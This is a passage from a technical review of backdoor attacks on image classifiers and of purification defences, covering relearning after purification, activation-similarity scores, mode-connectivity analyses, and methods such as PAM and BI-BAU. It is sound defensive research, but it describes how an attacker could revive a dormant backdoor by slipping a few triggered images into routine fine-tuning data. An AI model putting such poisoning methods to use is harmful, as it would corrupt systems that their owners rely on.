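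A surviving detector is still a risk, since a few poisoned images would be enough to reconnect it. Strengthening the trigger should change the answer if the network has kept a complete backdoor that is slightly too weak, but not if it has kept only the detector. The retuning results so far do not distinguish between these two cases.

### Revival after pruning

Some reports describe backdoors returning without any poisoned images. The earliest is a remark in the 2020 study by Li and colleagues, in the appendix on their Fine-Pruning experiments. They found, though they give no numbers, that even one pass of the fine-tuning that follows pruning might reactivate the backdoor, so they left the fine-tuning out.

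Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 0.7% or less in five of the six combinations of attack and network. However, clean accuracy on VGG-19 fell from 91.3% to 72.6% in the label-consistent case, a loss that fine-tuning would normally repair.

This finding is compatible with the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, even though fine-tuning did most of the removal in theirs. If pruning has already brought the ASR close to zero, fine-tuning can hardly lower it further and may raise it. If pruning has failed, the backdoor is still active, so fine-tuning has nothing to revive. The groups also used different network designs and chose how much to prune in different ways.

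One possible mechanism is that some of the remaining neurons still respond weakly to the trigger. Fine-tuning strengthens the remaining neurons to make up for the missing ones, and may also strengthen their response to the trigger. Li and colleagues did not investigate this.

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024), by contrast, recommends fine-tuning after pruning because it helps remove parts of the backdoor from layers that pruning did not touch. But its fine-tuning data includes triggered images with their correct labels, so the method is closer to exact purification than to the clean fine-tuning that worried Li and colleagues.

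### Harmless further training

If clean fine-tuning could generally revive purified backdoors, the practical risk would be much greater, because owners routinely fine-tune their networks and the revival would need no attacker. The direct evidence is thin. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, say that when they planted ordinary backdoors and then trained them away, further fine-tuning often partly restored them. Like Li and colleagues, they report no numbers for this.

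Their measured results concern backdoors that an attacker has built to lie dormant and return. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger worked on 0.07% of images while the backdoor was dormant and on 94.07% after the user fine-tuned the network on clean images. Across three network designs, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was between 86% and 94% for BadNets and between 49% and 85% for SSBA.

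The effect was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet. BadNets reached 32.70% on ResNet-18 and 27.00% on VGG16. On EfficientNet-B0 it stayed at 0.04%, but fine-tuning every layer instead of only some raised it to nearly 30%.

These networks would pass the usual test even if the inspector knew the trigger, so a network with a very low ASR can still contain a backdoor that clean fine-tuning can bring back. These results don't show how often this happens by accident, because the attacker designed the dormant state to be disturbed by later training, which a defender's purification doesn't aim to do. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes another purpose-built attack, in which a request to delete some clean training data raised the ASR, sometimes more than doubling it.

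The best-controlled evidence on harmless training comes from machine unlearning, a related problem. Siddiqui and colleagues made CIFAR-10 classifiers forget a set of training images, such as a tenth of the airplanes, then fine-tuned them on the remaining images and 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. When fine-tuning included no forgotten images, accuracy on the forgotten images that were atypical of their class still rose from about 50% to nearly 100% for many of the unlearning methods. A network trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%.

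The test needed atypical images. A network that has never seen a typical airplane photo will usually still classify it correctly, because the photo resembles other airplanes. On typical images, the unlearned networks and the control behaved alike, so the test could not have detected retained memories. A task that is too easy hides savings, as does too large a dose of poisoned images.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports a related result for face recognition. After a network had been made to forget a person, a little further training restored its attention to that person's eyes, nose and mouth. The training was an attack designed to restore the forgotten identity, so it is closer to retuning than to harmless use.

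There is less reason to expect backdoors to return in the same way, even though a triggered frog labelled "airplane" is about as atypical as a training image can be. Fine-tuning on other airplanes pushes the network towards the correct label for a forgotten airplane, but fine-tuning on clean frogs does not train it to label a frog with a patch "airplane". Any effect on the triggered frog is more likely to favour "frog". Consistent with this, plain fine-tuning on more clean images lowered the ASR of the Blended backdoor further in experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

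The one case where relearning failed is also evidence against a general effect. The ANP-purified network with 1% Blended poisoning kept an ASR below 1% after five passes of training on 999 clean images and one poisoned image.

Min and colleagues could have settled much of this by also retuning on 1,000 clean images and no poisoned ones. The result would show how much of the return to 100% depends on the poisoned images. A longer run on new images, instead of ones from the original training set, would resemble how an owner updates a network. Until someone publishes such results, the only support for the claim that ordinary fine-tuning revives purified backdoors is two remarks without figures and some analogies.

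### Who could do this in practice

To retune a network directly, an attacker must be able to change its weights, and Min and colleagues accept that attackers rarely can. An attacker with that access could plant a new backdoor using as many poisoned images as they liked, and would gain little from the remains of the old one.

An attacker could more realistically poison the data used for a later update. Suppose a company purifies a downloaded network, then fine-tunes it every month on pictures its customers send in. The original attacker could submit a few triggered pictures with the target label, and on the evidence above, five in a thousand might be enough to restore the backdoor. Somewhat more pictures would probably implant a backdoor in a clean network too, so the surviving structure helps the attacker mainly when they can place very few pictures or when the owner's checks would catch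 a larger batch.

A model could even relearn the backdoor by accident if the trigger is an everyday object. If the person targeted in the purple-sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues sent in new photographs of themselves wearing similar sunglasses, the photographs would link the trigger to the target despite being correctly labelled. Whether this would restore a purified backdoor is untested. It would probably be harder than retuning with mislabelled images, because correctly labelled images with a plain patch failed in experiments by Turner and colleagues.

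Relearning is a useful test even if nobody ever attacks this way, because it reveals differences between purification methods that don't show up in the ASR, such as those between FST and exact purification. Researchers can use it to find which methods leave the network closest to one that never had the backdoor. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test or measure the ASR.

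## What remains in the network: activations and the loss landscape

Fast relearning is evidence that purification leaves something behind, but it doesn't show what. The network might keep a complete backdoor that is slightly too weak, or only the part that detects the trigger. Zhu and colleagues looked for the remains directly by comparing how neurons respond to triggered images before and after purification, and Min and colleagues did so by studying the networks between the backdoored and purified weights.

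### A score for surviving activations

Zhu and colleagues propose the backdoor existence coefficient in their study of reactivation. Computing it requires a set of triggered images and three networks with the same architecture: the backdoored network, its purified version, and a clean network.

To choose neurons, the researchers first calculate each neuron's trigger-activated change in every layer of the backdoored network. For example, a neuron whose activation averages 0.2 without the trigger and 3.2 with it has a change of 3.0. They keep the neurons most closely linked to the trigger, then take the neurons in the same positions in the other two networks.

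The second step measures how similarly two networks respond, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form, this is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are tables of the two networks' outputs, with a row for each image and a column for each output. The calculation first subtracts each column's average, which is the "centring". ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and for a single neuron in each network it is the squared correlation between their outputs. If one neuron's centred outputs on three images are −1, 0 and 1 and the other's are −2, 0 and 2, the CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. If the other's are 1, −2 and 1, it is 0.

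The last step puts these similarities on a common scale:

coefficient = average over layers of (S_PB − S_CB) / (S_BB − S_CB)

S_PB is the CKA between the purified and backdoored networks, S_CB is the CKA between the clean and backdoored networks, and S_BB is the CKA between the backdoored network and itself, which is always 1. The backdoored network therefore scores 1 and the clean one 0. If a layer has S_PB = 0.8 and S_CB = 0.3, it contributes 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

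Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high in purified networks whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was notably high for FST and lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. They suggest that these three methods change the network's internal responses more because their objectives resemble adversarial training, whereas FST mainly disrupts the output by starting with a new last layer. They also plotted the activations of the last four convolutional layers and found that the neurons that had responded strongly to the trigger in the backdoored network still stood out after purification. They conclude from this that the backdoor is dormant.

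### What a high coefficient can mean

CKA ignores overall scale, so a network's score would stay the same if all its responses shrank to a tenth of their former size. A high coefficient therefore does not establish that the neurons still respond strongly to the trigger.

Centring may also hide how much purification weakens the response to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues calculate the CKA on triggered images only, so if a neuron responds to the patch by the same amount in every image, subtracting the average removes that response. Suppose a neuron in the backdoored network outputs 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 on three triggered images, and after purification it outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0. The response to the trigger has almost vanished, but the centred values are 0, 0.1 and −0.1 in both cases, so the CKA is 1. Including the same images without the trigger would fix this, because the trigger's effect would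 then vary across the images.

Another problem is that the purified network started from the backdoored network's weights, so neurons at the same position in a layer usually still do much the same thing in both networks. If the clean network was trained from different random weights, its neurons at those positions may do something unrelated. The purified network would then resemble the backdoored one more than the clean network does, even if purification had removed the backdoor completely. An exactly purified network would be a good check, because it also started from the backdoored network's weights but hardly relearns the backdoor. If it scored nearly as high as FST, the coefficient would mostly reflect this shared origin.

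The plotted activations are better evidence on this point because they show the responses directly, though only for a few layers and examples. Even a strong surviving response in the middle of the network would be consistent with either account of what purification leaves. FST replaces the last layer, so it could remove the connection to the target class while leaving the detector intact. The coefficient averages over all layers, so this would barely change it.

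Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the coefficient predicts how often an optimised trigger works when the attacker can see the weights. For each attack, they correlated the two across six purification methods, and most of the correlations were strong. With only six points, however, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.99. For several attacks, Neural Cleanse had left the ASR unchanged, so one of the six points probably came from a nearly unpurified network, which would be expected to have high values on both measures.

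Correlation also doesn't measure how much the success rates differ. For Blended, the six success rates after the search all lie between 98.37% and 99.93%, so a strong correlation would mean only that the coefficient ranks methods an attacker can defeat almost equally easily. On BadNets, I-BAU had the second-highest success rate of the six, at 97.42%, although its coefficient is among the lower ones overall.

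The two measures could also move together for a reason other than the backdoor. Training against adversarial perturbations makes a network harder to fool with any small perturbation and, according to Zhu and colleagues' explanation, also lowers the coefficient. SAU could therefore do well on both measures whether or not it removed the backdoor.

Relearning doesn't depend on an added perturbation, so it would be a better outcome to predict from the coefficient. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, I-BAU had a higher average ASR after retuning than FST, the reverse of what the two methods' coefficients would suggest. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different poisoning rates and slightly different networks. Nobody seems to have measured the coefficient and relearning on the same set of networks.

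### The straight line between two networks

Min and colleagues looked at weights instead of activations. They took a backdoored network with weights W₀ and a purified version with weights W₁, and mixed them in varying proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixed network is the backdoored network, and at t = 1 it is the purified one. At t = 0.3, every weight is 70% of its backdoored value plus 30% of its purified value. The researcher builds each mixed network and measures its error without any further training. If the error stays low all the way from t = 0 to t = 1, the two networks are said to have linear mode connectivity.

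A toy classifier with two weights illustrates such a measurement. The weight c is how strongly a picture's content supports the correct class, and b is how strongly the trigger supports the target class. The classifier gives a triggered picture the target class whenever b is larger than c. In all three versions of the classifier, c = 4. The backdoored version has b = 8 and the purified version has b = 0. The exactly purified version has b = −12 because it has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class.

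| t | b on the way to the purified version | Answer | b on the way to the exactly purified version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Target | 8 | Target |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | Target | 6 | Target |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | Target | 2 | Correct |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | Correct | −4 | Correct |
| 1 | 0 | Correct | −12 | Correct |

The backdoor works for every t below 0.5 on the first line, but only for t below 0.2 on the second. The weight c never changes, so the classifier labels clean pictures correctly throughout.

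Min and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Averaged over attacks, networks purified by practical methods tended to regain an ASR of more than 20% once t fell below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. On the line to the exactly purified network, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until t fell below 0.2, when it began to rise. They repeated the measurement with poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, on two larger networks, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

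For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they also drew a straight line from each of the other purified networks to the exactly purified one. The ASR stayed low along every line.

### Whether the basins are separate

Min and colleagues explain these results using the loss landscape, which pictures the loss as the height of a surface over all possible weight settings. A basin is a low region of that surface, and a barrier is high ground between two basins. They conclude that backdoored and purified networks lie in different basins. In their account, practical purification stops too close to the backdoored network, while exact purification moves far enough away that retuning cannot easily return to it.

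The first half of this account goes beyond the evidence. A barrier normally means that error on the path between two networks is higher than at either end. Min and colleagues plot backdoor error, which is 100% minus the ASR. It is close to zero for the backdoored network and close to 100% for the purified one, as purification is meant to ensure. A curve that rises from one level to the other could be a simple slope rather than a barrier.

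Even if there were a ridge, it would hardly show up in backdoor error. The exactly purified networks in the main experiment have an average ASR of 1.34%, so their backdoor error is 98.66%, and a ridge on the path to them could rise at most 1.34 points above that. Measuring the loss on triggered images would avoid this ceiling, since loss can keep growing after every answer is wrong.

Whether a barrier appears also depends on how its height is defined. A common definition measures height from the average error of the two networks at the ends of the path, which works well when both perform about equally. If their errors are roughly 0% and 99%, the average is about 50%, and the purified network itself would count as a barrier about 49 points high.

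Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, give an example of a real barrier. They took two networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations and joined them with a curved path trained on ordinary images. Along the path, the loss on ordinary images stayed flat, but the loss on perturbed images rose in the middle, so the networks there were less robust than those at either end.

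The word "basin" is also awkward here, because only one end of the line lies in a basin, whichever labels are used. When triggered images are labelled with the target class, the backdoored network has a low loss and the purified network has a high one. When the same images are labelled correctly, the purified network has the low loss and the backdoored network has the high one.

The backdoored and purified networks both do well on clean images, which are the usual data for testing connectivity. Min and colleagues measured clean error along the line between the two networks, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and found almost no barrier. By the usual standard, purification therefore leaves the network in the same basin it started in.

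The toy classifier shows that the curves can be explained without separate basins. With the standard loss for a two-way choice, its loss surface is convex, so it has no ridges, yet the backdoor still returns early on one line and late on the other. The toy classifier also reproduces the connection between purified networks, since b stays below 4 all the way from 0 to −12.

That last connection is weak evidence for a protective basin in any case, because sharing a region with the exactly purified network did not protect the five practically purified networks. All five connect to it with no rise in ASR along the path, but all five relearned the backdoor far more readily than it did.

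Fast relearning is evidence against a high ridge in the loss. Retuning moves downhill in small steps, so a short run would have trouble crossing such a ridge or getting around it. A gentle slope from the purified weights towards the backdoor fits the results better.

### What the curves say about residue

The second half of the account, that exact purification moves the network further from the backdoor, is more plausible. It matches the toy model, in which training on correctly labelled triggered pictures pushes b far below zero. It also has some experimental support. Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization to push purified networks further along this line, and it greatly reduced relearning. This is better evidence than a comparison of curves because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

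But the curves do not show that a purified network has kept part of its backdoor. In the toy example, the purified network has b = 0, so nothing links the trigger to the target class. The target class still returns below t = 0.5 because mixing in the backdoored weights restores that link. Any network would show some of the backdoor if most of its weights came from a backdoored one.

To see how much of the curve reflects residue, an experimenter would need the same curve for a network that never had the backdoor. The experimenter could train one network on clean data for a while, then copy it and continue training one copy on clean data and the other on poisoned data. Networks that share their early training can often be joined by a straight line of low clean error, whereas separately trained networks often perform badly when mixed. If the ASR on the line from the poisoned copy to the clean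 copy also passed 20% near the midpoint, the curves for purified networks would be unremarkable.

The toy model also wrongly predicts that a never-backdoored network would learn the backdoor as fast as a purified one relearns it, because both have b = 0. Real never-backdoored controls learn it far more slowly, perhaps because they lack the trigger detector built into the toy model.

The curves also show position only as a fraction of the line between two sets of weights, without the line's length. Suppose the backdoored and purified weights are 10 units apart, and the ASR returns at t = 0.5, measured from the backdoored weights. Retuning that went straight back would have to cover 5 units. For an exactly purified network 20 units away whose ASR returns at t = 0.2, it would have to cover 16. But if that network were only 6 units away, it would have to cover 4.8, less than for the first network.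 Min and colleagues describe exact purification as more distant but don't report these lengths, and the curves alone cannot establish that claim.

Retuning might reach different weights that also link the trigger to the target class, rather than lead straight back to the original backdoored weights. Using the same straight-line interpolation between the retuned network and the original backdoored one would help show whether retuning restores the old backdoor or builds a similar one nearby.

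### Curved paths as a repair

Researchers had used paths between networks to remove backdoors before they used them to explain relearning. In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues separately trained two VGG networks on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data, so that both had the backdoor. They joined them with a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. The researchers trained θ on a small set of clean images so that networks all along the curve would classify clean images well.

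Most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had an ASR near zero. At t = 0.1, with 2,500 clean images, the ASR was 1.1% and clean accuracy was 88%. Plain fine-tuning gave an ASR of 1.5% and clean accuracy of 84%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, both methods reached 89% clean accuracy with 250 clean images, but the ASR was 4.3% for the curve and 63% for fine-tuning.

The result at t = 0.1 seems surprising given the straight-line experiments. The network there is 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂, so most of it comes from a backdoored network, and a straight-line mixture with that much backdoored weight would usually have regained much of its ASR. But a trained θ can lie far from both w₁ and w₂, so an 18% share of it may be enough to disrupt the backdoor.

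The two ends also differ in ways that a network and its purified copy do not. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two neurons along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but its list of weights changes. Separately trained networks usually have their neurons in different orders.

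Mixing two such networks can weaken a backdoor even when both have it. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 2 from the trigger and a weight of 3 to the target class, for a total effect of 2 × 3 = 6. A second neuron has zero for both weights. Swapping the neurons leaves the total at 6. Halfway between the original and the swapped version, each neuron has weights of 1 and 1.5, so the total effect is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Other functions of the network weaken in the same way. Training the curve on clean images can repair those functions, but it does not reward repairing the backdoor.

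This may explain why the method works less well in the more realistic case, where the defender has only one backdoored network. Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning that network and drawing the curve between the two versions, and reported that this also worked. Peng and colleagues retested the idea on PreAct-ResNet18, with triggers in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and a clean set equal to 5% of the data. They argue that a backdoored network and a lightly fine-tuned copy lie in the same basin and have the same neuron order, so the curve between them stays in the region where the backdoor works.

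Their own method makes a copy of the backdoored network and reorders its neurons to match the original as badly as possible. It uses clean images to train a curve between the two networks, then takes a network from near the middle of the curve. This damages clean accuracy as well, so the method puts the neurons back in matching order and trains a second curve to the backdoored network. It repeats the procedure three times. The table compares ASR (%) for the two methods.

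| Attack | Before purification | Curve to a fine-tuned copy | Curves using reordered neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74 | 7.62 | 1.90 |
| Blended | 99.61 | 99.01 | 10.53 |
| SSBA | 94.91 | 92.06 | 2.18 |
| Label-consistent | 98.33 | 99.94 | 2.38 |

The curve to a fine-tuned copy succeeded only against BadNets. Using reordered neurons lowered the ASR much further, but it reduced clean accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for the simpler curve. These ASRs were measured with the original trigger immediately after purification, and for other methods that measurement has predicted relearning poorly.

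Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the size of the weights, their upper bound on the loss along the curve is higher when the neurons are out of order. A higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so most of the support for the argument comes from the experiments.

### Connected networks and shared mechanisms

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a path between two networks is evidence of how they reach their answers. The researchers studied networks that can rely either on an object or on a spurious cue that accompanies it in training. They argue that if no straight line of low loss joins two networks, even after allowing for neuron order, the networks rely on different mechanisms. They also found that plain fine-tuning can leave a network's reliance on a spurious cue intact.

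A trigger is like a spurious cue that the attacker has added on purpose, so the second finding fits the weak results of plain fine-tuning against Blended. Under the first finding, a barrier on clean images would have been evidence that purification had changed the mechanism. Min and colleagues found almost no barrier, which leaves open whether the mechanism changed. Their result doesn't show that the backdoor survives, because two networks could classify clean images in the same way and differ only in their response to the trigger.

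Researchers have since used mode connectivity to study machine unlearning more generally. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports smooth paths between networks that have unlearned the same material, although some changes to the training procedure led to different basins. Two networks can therefore end up in separate basins because of how they were trained, even if they have unlearned the same material.

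### Distance, direction and sharpness

Even if exact purification protects a network by moving its weights further away, a large change in the weights is not enough on its own to protect it. For example, reordering a network's neurons can move its weights a long way without changing any of its outputs, including those for triggered images.

Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the weights of their two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, which reduced clean accuracy to 21% and 24% but left the ASR at 97% and 91%. Part of that ASR may have come from the damaged networks assigning the target class to almost every input, since a network that always did so would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%. Either way, the noise ruined the networks' clean accuracy before it stopped the trigger from working.

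*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unlearning in language models, makes the same point about relearning. It argues that resistance to relearning depends on whether the change is concentrated in the weights that matter for the forgotten material, while total distance measures only the size of the change. For an image backdoor, the corresponding measure would be how far purification moves the weights that link the trigger to the target class. This is hard to calculate without the trigger, which may be why exact purification does so much better than methods that don't have the trigger.

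The shape of the basin might matter as well as the distance travelled. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) argues that backdoored networks settle in sharper minima than clean ones, because they have to fit two kinds of data at once. The paper measures sharpness mainly by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this eigenvalue was 20.13 in a clean network and 616.35 in a backdoored one.

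Near a minimum, a step of length s in the steepest direction raises the loss by about half the eigenvalue times s². A step of 0.1 would therefore add about 0.1 to the clean network's loss and 3.1 to the backdoored network's. Karim and colleagues followed four attacks through training and found that this gap emerged as the networks learned both the clean images and the backdoor. The comparison does not isolate the backdoor's effect, because the backdoored network was also less accurate on clean images (89.57%, compared with 95.21% for the clean network).

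Karim and colleagues infer that moving a network to a smoother minimum should remove the backdoor, and FT-SAM is based on a similar idea. This approach can lower the ASR on the original trigger, but networks purified with FT-SAM still relearned the backdoor quickly in most cases.

Min and colleagues also combined the search for a flat minimum with training against the approximate triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs. On ResNet-18, the ASR after retuning was 100% for BadNets and Blended, 94.12% for SSBA and 92.01% for label-consistent poisoning. For Blended, the original trigger still worked on 42.49% of images even before retuning.

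One possible reason is that in a flat minimum, the clean loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, including back towards the backdoor. Almost all the images used in retuning are clean, and training on them would prevent a return to the backdoor only if that return made the network worse at classifying them. Clean error hardly changes along the straight line between the weights of the backdoored and purified networks, so training on clean images does little to prevent the return.

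## Purification designed to prevent reactivation

Clean images do little to stop a purified network from relearning its backdoor, so a defence has to change the weights along the path back to the backdoored network. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues proposed alongside their relearning experiments, does this directly. Two methods from 2026 take other approaches. One trains on perturbations that resemble the backdoor more closely than ordinary adversarial perturbations do, and the other removes suspicious directions from the weights.

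### Stepping back towards the backdoor

PAM starts with BTI-DBF, which reconstructs approximate triggers. The defender adds these to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and mixes the results with ordinary clean images. Every training step then makes a temporary move from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient at that point, and applies it to the current weights:

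d = W₀ − W

V = W + ρ · d / ‖d‖

W ← W − η · ∇L(V)

W₀ stands for the backdoored weights, W for the current ones and V for the temporary ones. L is the average loss on the tuning images, η is the learning rate and ρ is the length of the temporary move. Dividing by ‖d‖ keeps that length the same however far W is from W₀. Training begins at W₀, where d is zero and has no direction, so the first update has to be an ordinary one.

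The two-weight toy classifier shows why the detour helps. It gives a triggered picture the target class when b, the weight from the trigger, is larger than c, the weight from the picture's content. Suppose c is 4 and purification has already lowered b from 8 to 0. The classifier now classifies triggered pictures correctly, so ordinary training on them barely changes it. With the standard loss for a two-way choice, the gradient for b is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. If ρ is 5, PAM computes the gradient at b = 5, where the classifier is wrong again and the gradient is 0.73. PAM's correction is about 40 times larger, and it keeps pushing b below zero, as exact purification does.

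Like PAM, FT-SAM computes its gradient at disturbed weights, but it moves them in whichever direction raises the loss most. When FT-SAM used BTI-DBF's triggers, the ASR after relearning still exceeded 92% for every attack. PAM, with triggers from the same source, kept it between 2.69% and 8.31%. The comparison suggests that PAM works because it temporarily moves the weights toward the backdoor, and not merely because it trains at disturbed weights.

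### PAM in its designers' tests

The table shows averages over attacks for ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and the other figures are ASRs in percent. The averages for the never-backdoored control are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Loss of clean accuracy | PAM, before relearning | PAM, after relearning | Exact purification, after relearning | Never backdoored, after relearning |
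|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Min and colleagues write that the ASR after relearning is below 4.5% on all three datasets and that clean accuracy falls by around 2%, but their tables support neither claim for Tiny ImageNet. The improvement is still large, since the five practical methods they compared had average ASRs between 83.9% and 98.3% after relearning on CIFAR-10.

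PAM networks still relearned some backdoors faster than the control, a network that had never been backdoored. On Tiny ImageNet, SSBA reached 14.26% after PAM and 2.72% in the control, while BadNets reached 7.81% and 0.76%. On CIFAR-10, Blended was lower after PAM (2.69%) than in the control (8.12%), but that control figure comes from retuning with a single poisoned image and varied a good deal between experiments.

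The choice of ρ is a weakness in these tests. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set it to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA, and to 0.9 for BadNets and label-consistent poisoning. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not tailor ρ to it this way. They suggest instead choosing ρ so that clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, stays above a fixed threshold such as 92%.

They report a range of step sizes only for Blended on CIFAR-10:

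| ρ | Clean accuracy after PAM (%) | ASR after PAM (%) | ASR after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Four of the five settings pass a 92% threshold, including the one with an ASR of 33.29%, so the rule is useful only if the defender chooses the largest ρ that passes. Here that would be 0.7, which works about as well as the 0.5 that Min and colleagues used. The threshold also has to suit the network, since no step size would have met 92% on their DenseNet-161 networks, which were less than 91% accurate before purification.

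### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

Neural networks often abruptly get worse at an old task when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of FT-SAM, treat this as something a defender can use. They describe a purified network as having learned three tasks in turn: classifying clean images, responding to the trigger, and unlearning. They call unlearning complete if the final network gives the same outputs, on both clean and triggered images, as a network that learned only the clean task.

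To find out what complete unlearning requires, they use an approximation suited to very wide networks, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights:

f_after(x) − f_before(x) = ⟨g(x), θ_after − θ_before⟩

In this formula, f(x) is the output for image x, θ stands for the weights, and g(x) describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. The approximation treats g(x) as fixed throughout training.

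Suppose a network has two weights, g is (1, 0) for a clean image and (0, 1) for a triggered one, and learning the backdoor moved the weights by (0, 3). This raised the triggered image's output by 3 and left the clean image's output unchanged. Moving the weights by (0, −3) reverses the change exactly. Moving them by (0, −2) leaves a third of the backdoor's effect, and moving them by (−1, −3) removes all of it but lowers the clean image's output by 1. Unlearning should therefore move the weights in the direction opposite to the backdoor's change and at right angles to g for clean images.

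These two requirements conflict when the backdoor and the clean task use the same weights. If g for the triggered image were (1, 1), a move of (−1.5, −1.5) would lower its output by 3 but also lower the clean output by 1.5. Zhu and colleagues expect attacks with this overlap to be the hardest to remove without harming accuracy.

Real networks are not linear, and the derivation assumes that the backdoor and the clean task are independent, which is least true of the hardest attacks. It also assumes that the network learns the clean task before the backdoor, although a poisoned network normally learns both together. Zhu and colleagues taught a ResNet-18 the clean task and a BadNets backdoor in either order and found similar clean accuracy and ASR, but BadNets is one of the easier backdoors to separate from ordinary classification. The derivation is best treated as a guide for designing a method,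 which then has to succeed in experiments.

### BI-BAU

Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU) needs training images that resemble triggered ones in their effect, so that the backdoored network misclassifies them, ideally as the target class, but a clean network would classify them correctly. The defender has no clean network, so BI-BAU uses the partly purified one instead. It alternates between searching for perturbations that produce such images and training the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Each round of training should make the network a better substitute for a clean one in the next search.

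Adversarial unlearning methods such as I-BAU and SAU already alternate in this way. BI-BAU adds terms that target the backdoor. During the search, one term favours perturbations that shift an image's features along the difference between the backdoored and current last layers. During training, another rewards changes to the weights that matter most for the perturbed images. Further terms protect the image's original content and the weights that matter for clean images.

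Zhu and colleagues tested these additions on BadNets, Refool, SSBA and Input-Aware. After plain adversarial training, networks relearned the backdoors to an average attack success rate of 65.67%. Adding only the terms that protect clean performance raised this to 74.62%, while adding only the terms aimed at the backdoor lowered it to 6.82%. Adding all the terms lowered it to 5.50%, with clean accuracy 3.3 points higher than with the backdoor terms alone. This is good evidence that most of the resistance comes from targeting the backdoor, not from adversarial training in general.

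### Ten attacks on the same defences

The main comparison covers ten attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, several harder than those Min and colleagues used. Refool's trigger imitates a reflection. SIG and Narcissus poison only correctly labelled images of the target class, and Narcissus needs to poison just 25 images, or 0.05% of the training set. Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch use a weakened trigger during training and leave the correct labels on some triggered images, which makes clean and triggered images harder to tell apart inside the network.

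Zhu and colleagues include their own version of exact purification as an idealised reference. The table gives the ASR (%) after relearning and after the query-based reactivation attack, in which a generator produces an optimised trigger for each image. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't require knowledge of the target class.

| Attack | PAM, relearned | PAM, optimised trigger | BI-BAU, relearned | BI-BAU, optimised trigger | Idealised reference, relearned |
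|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.10 | 11.00 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 20.00 | 0.20 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 19.40 | 16.60 | 12.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refool | 82.50 | 68.20 | 11.60 | 2.90 | 70.80 |
| Input-Aware | 9.60 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 4.60 | 0.80 |
| SSBA | 1.90 | 2.10 | 7.00 | 14.80 | 26.10 |
| SIG | 69.62 | 34.16 | 33.77 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 72.66 | 57.94 | 20.92 | 8.38 | 2.60 |
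| Adaptive Blend | 72.50 | 72.20 | 4.90 | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive Patch | 45.60 | 38.30 | 19.00 | 14.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | 45.18 | 30.72 | 12.48 | 5.75 | 10.04 |

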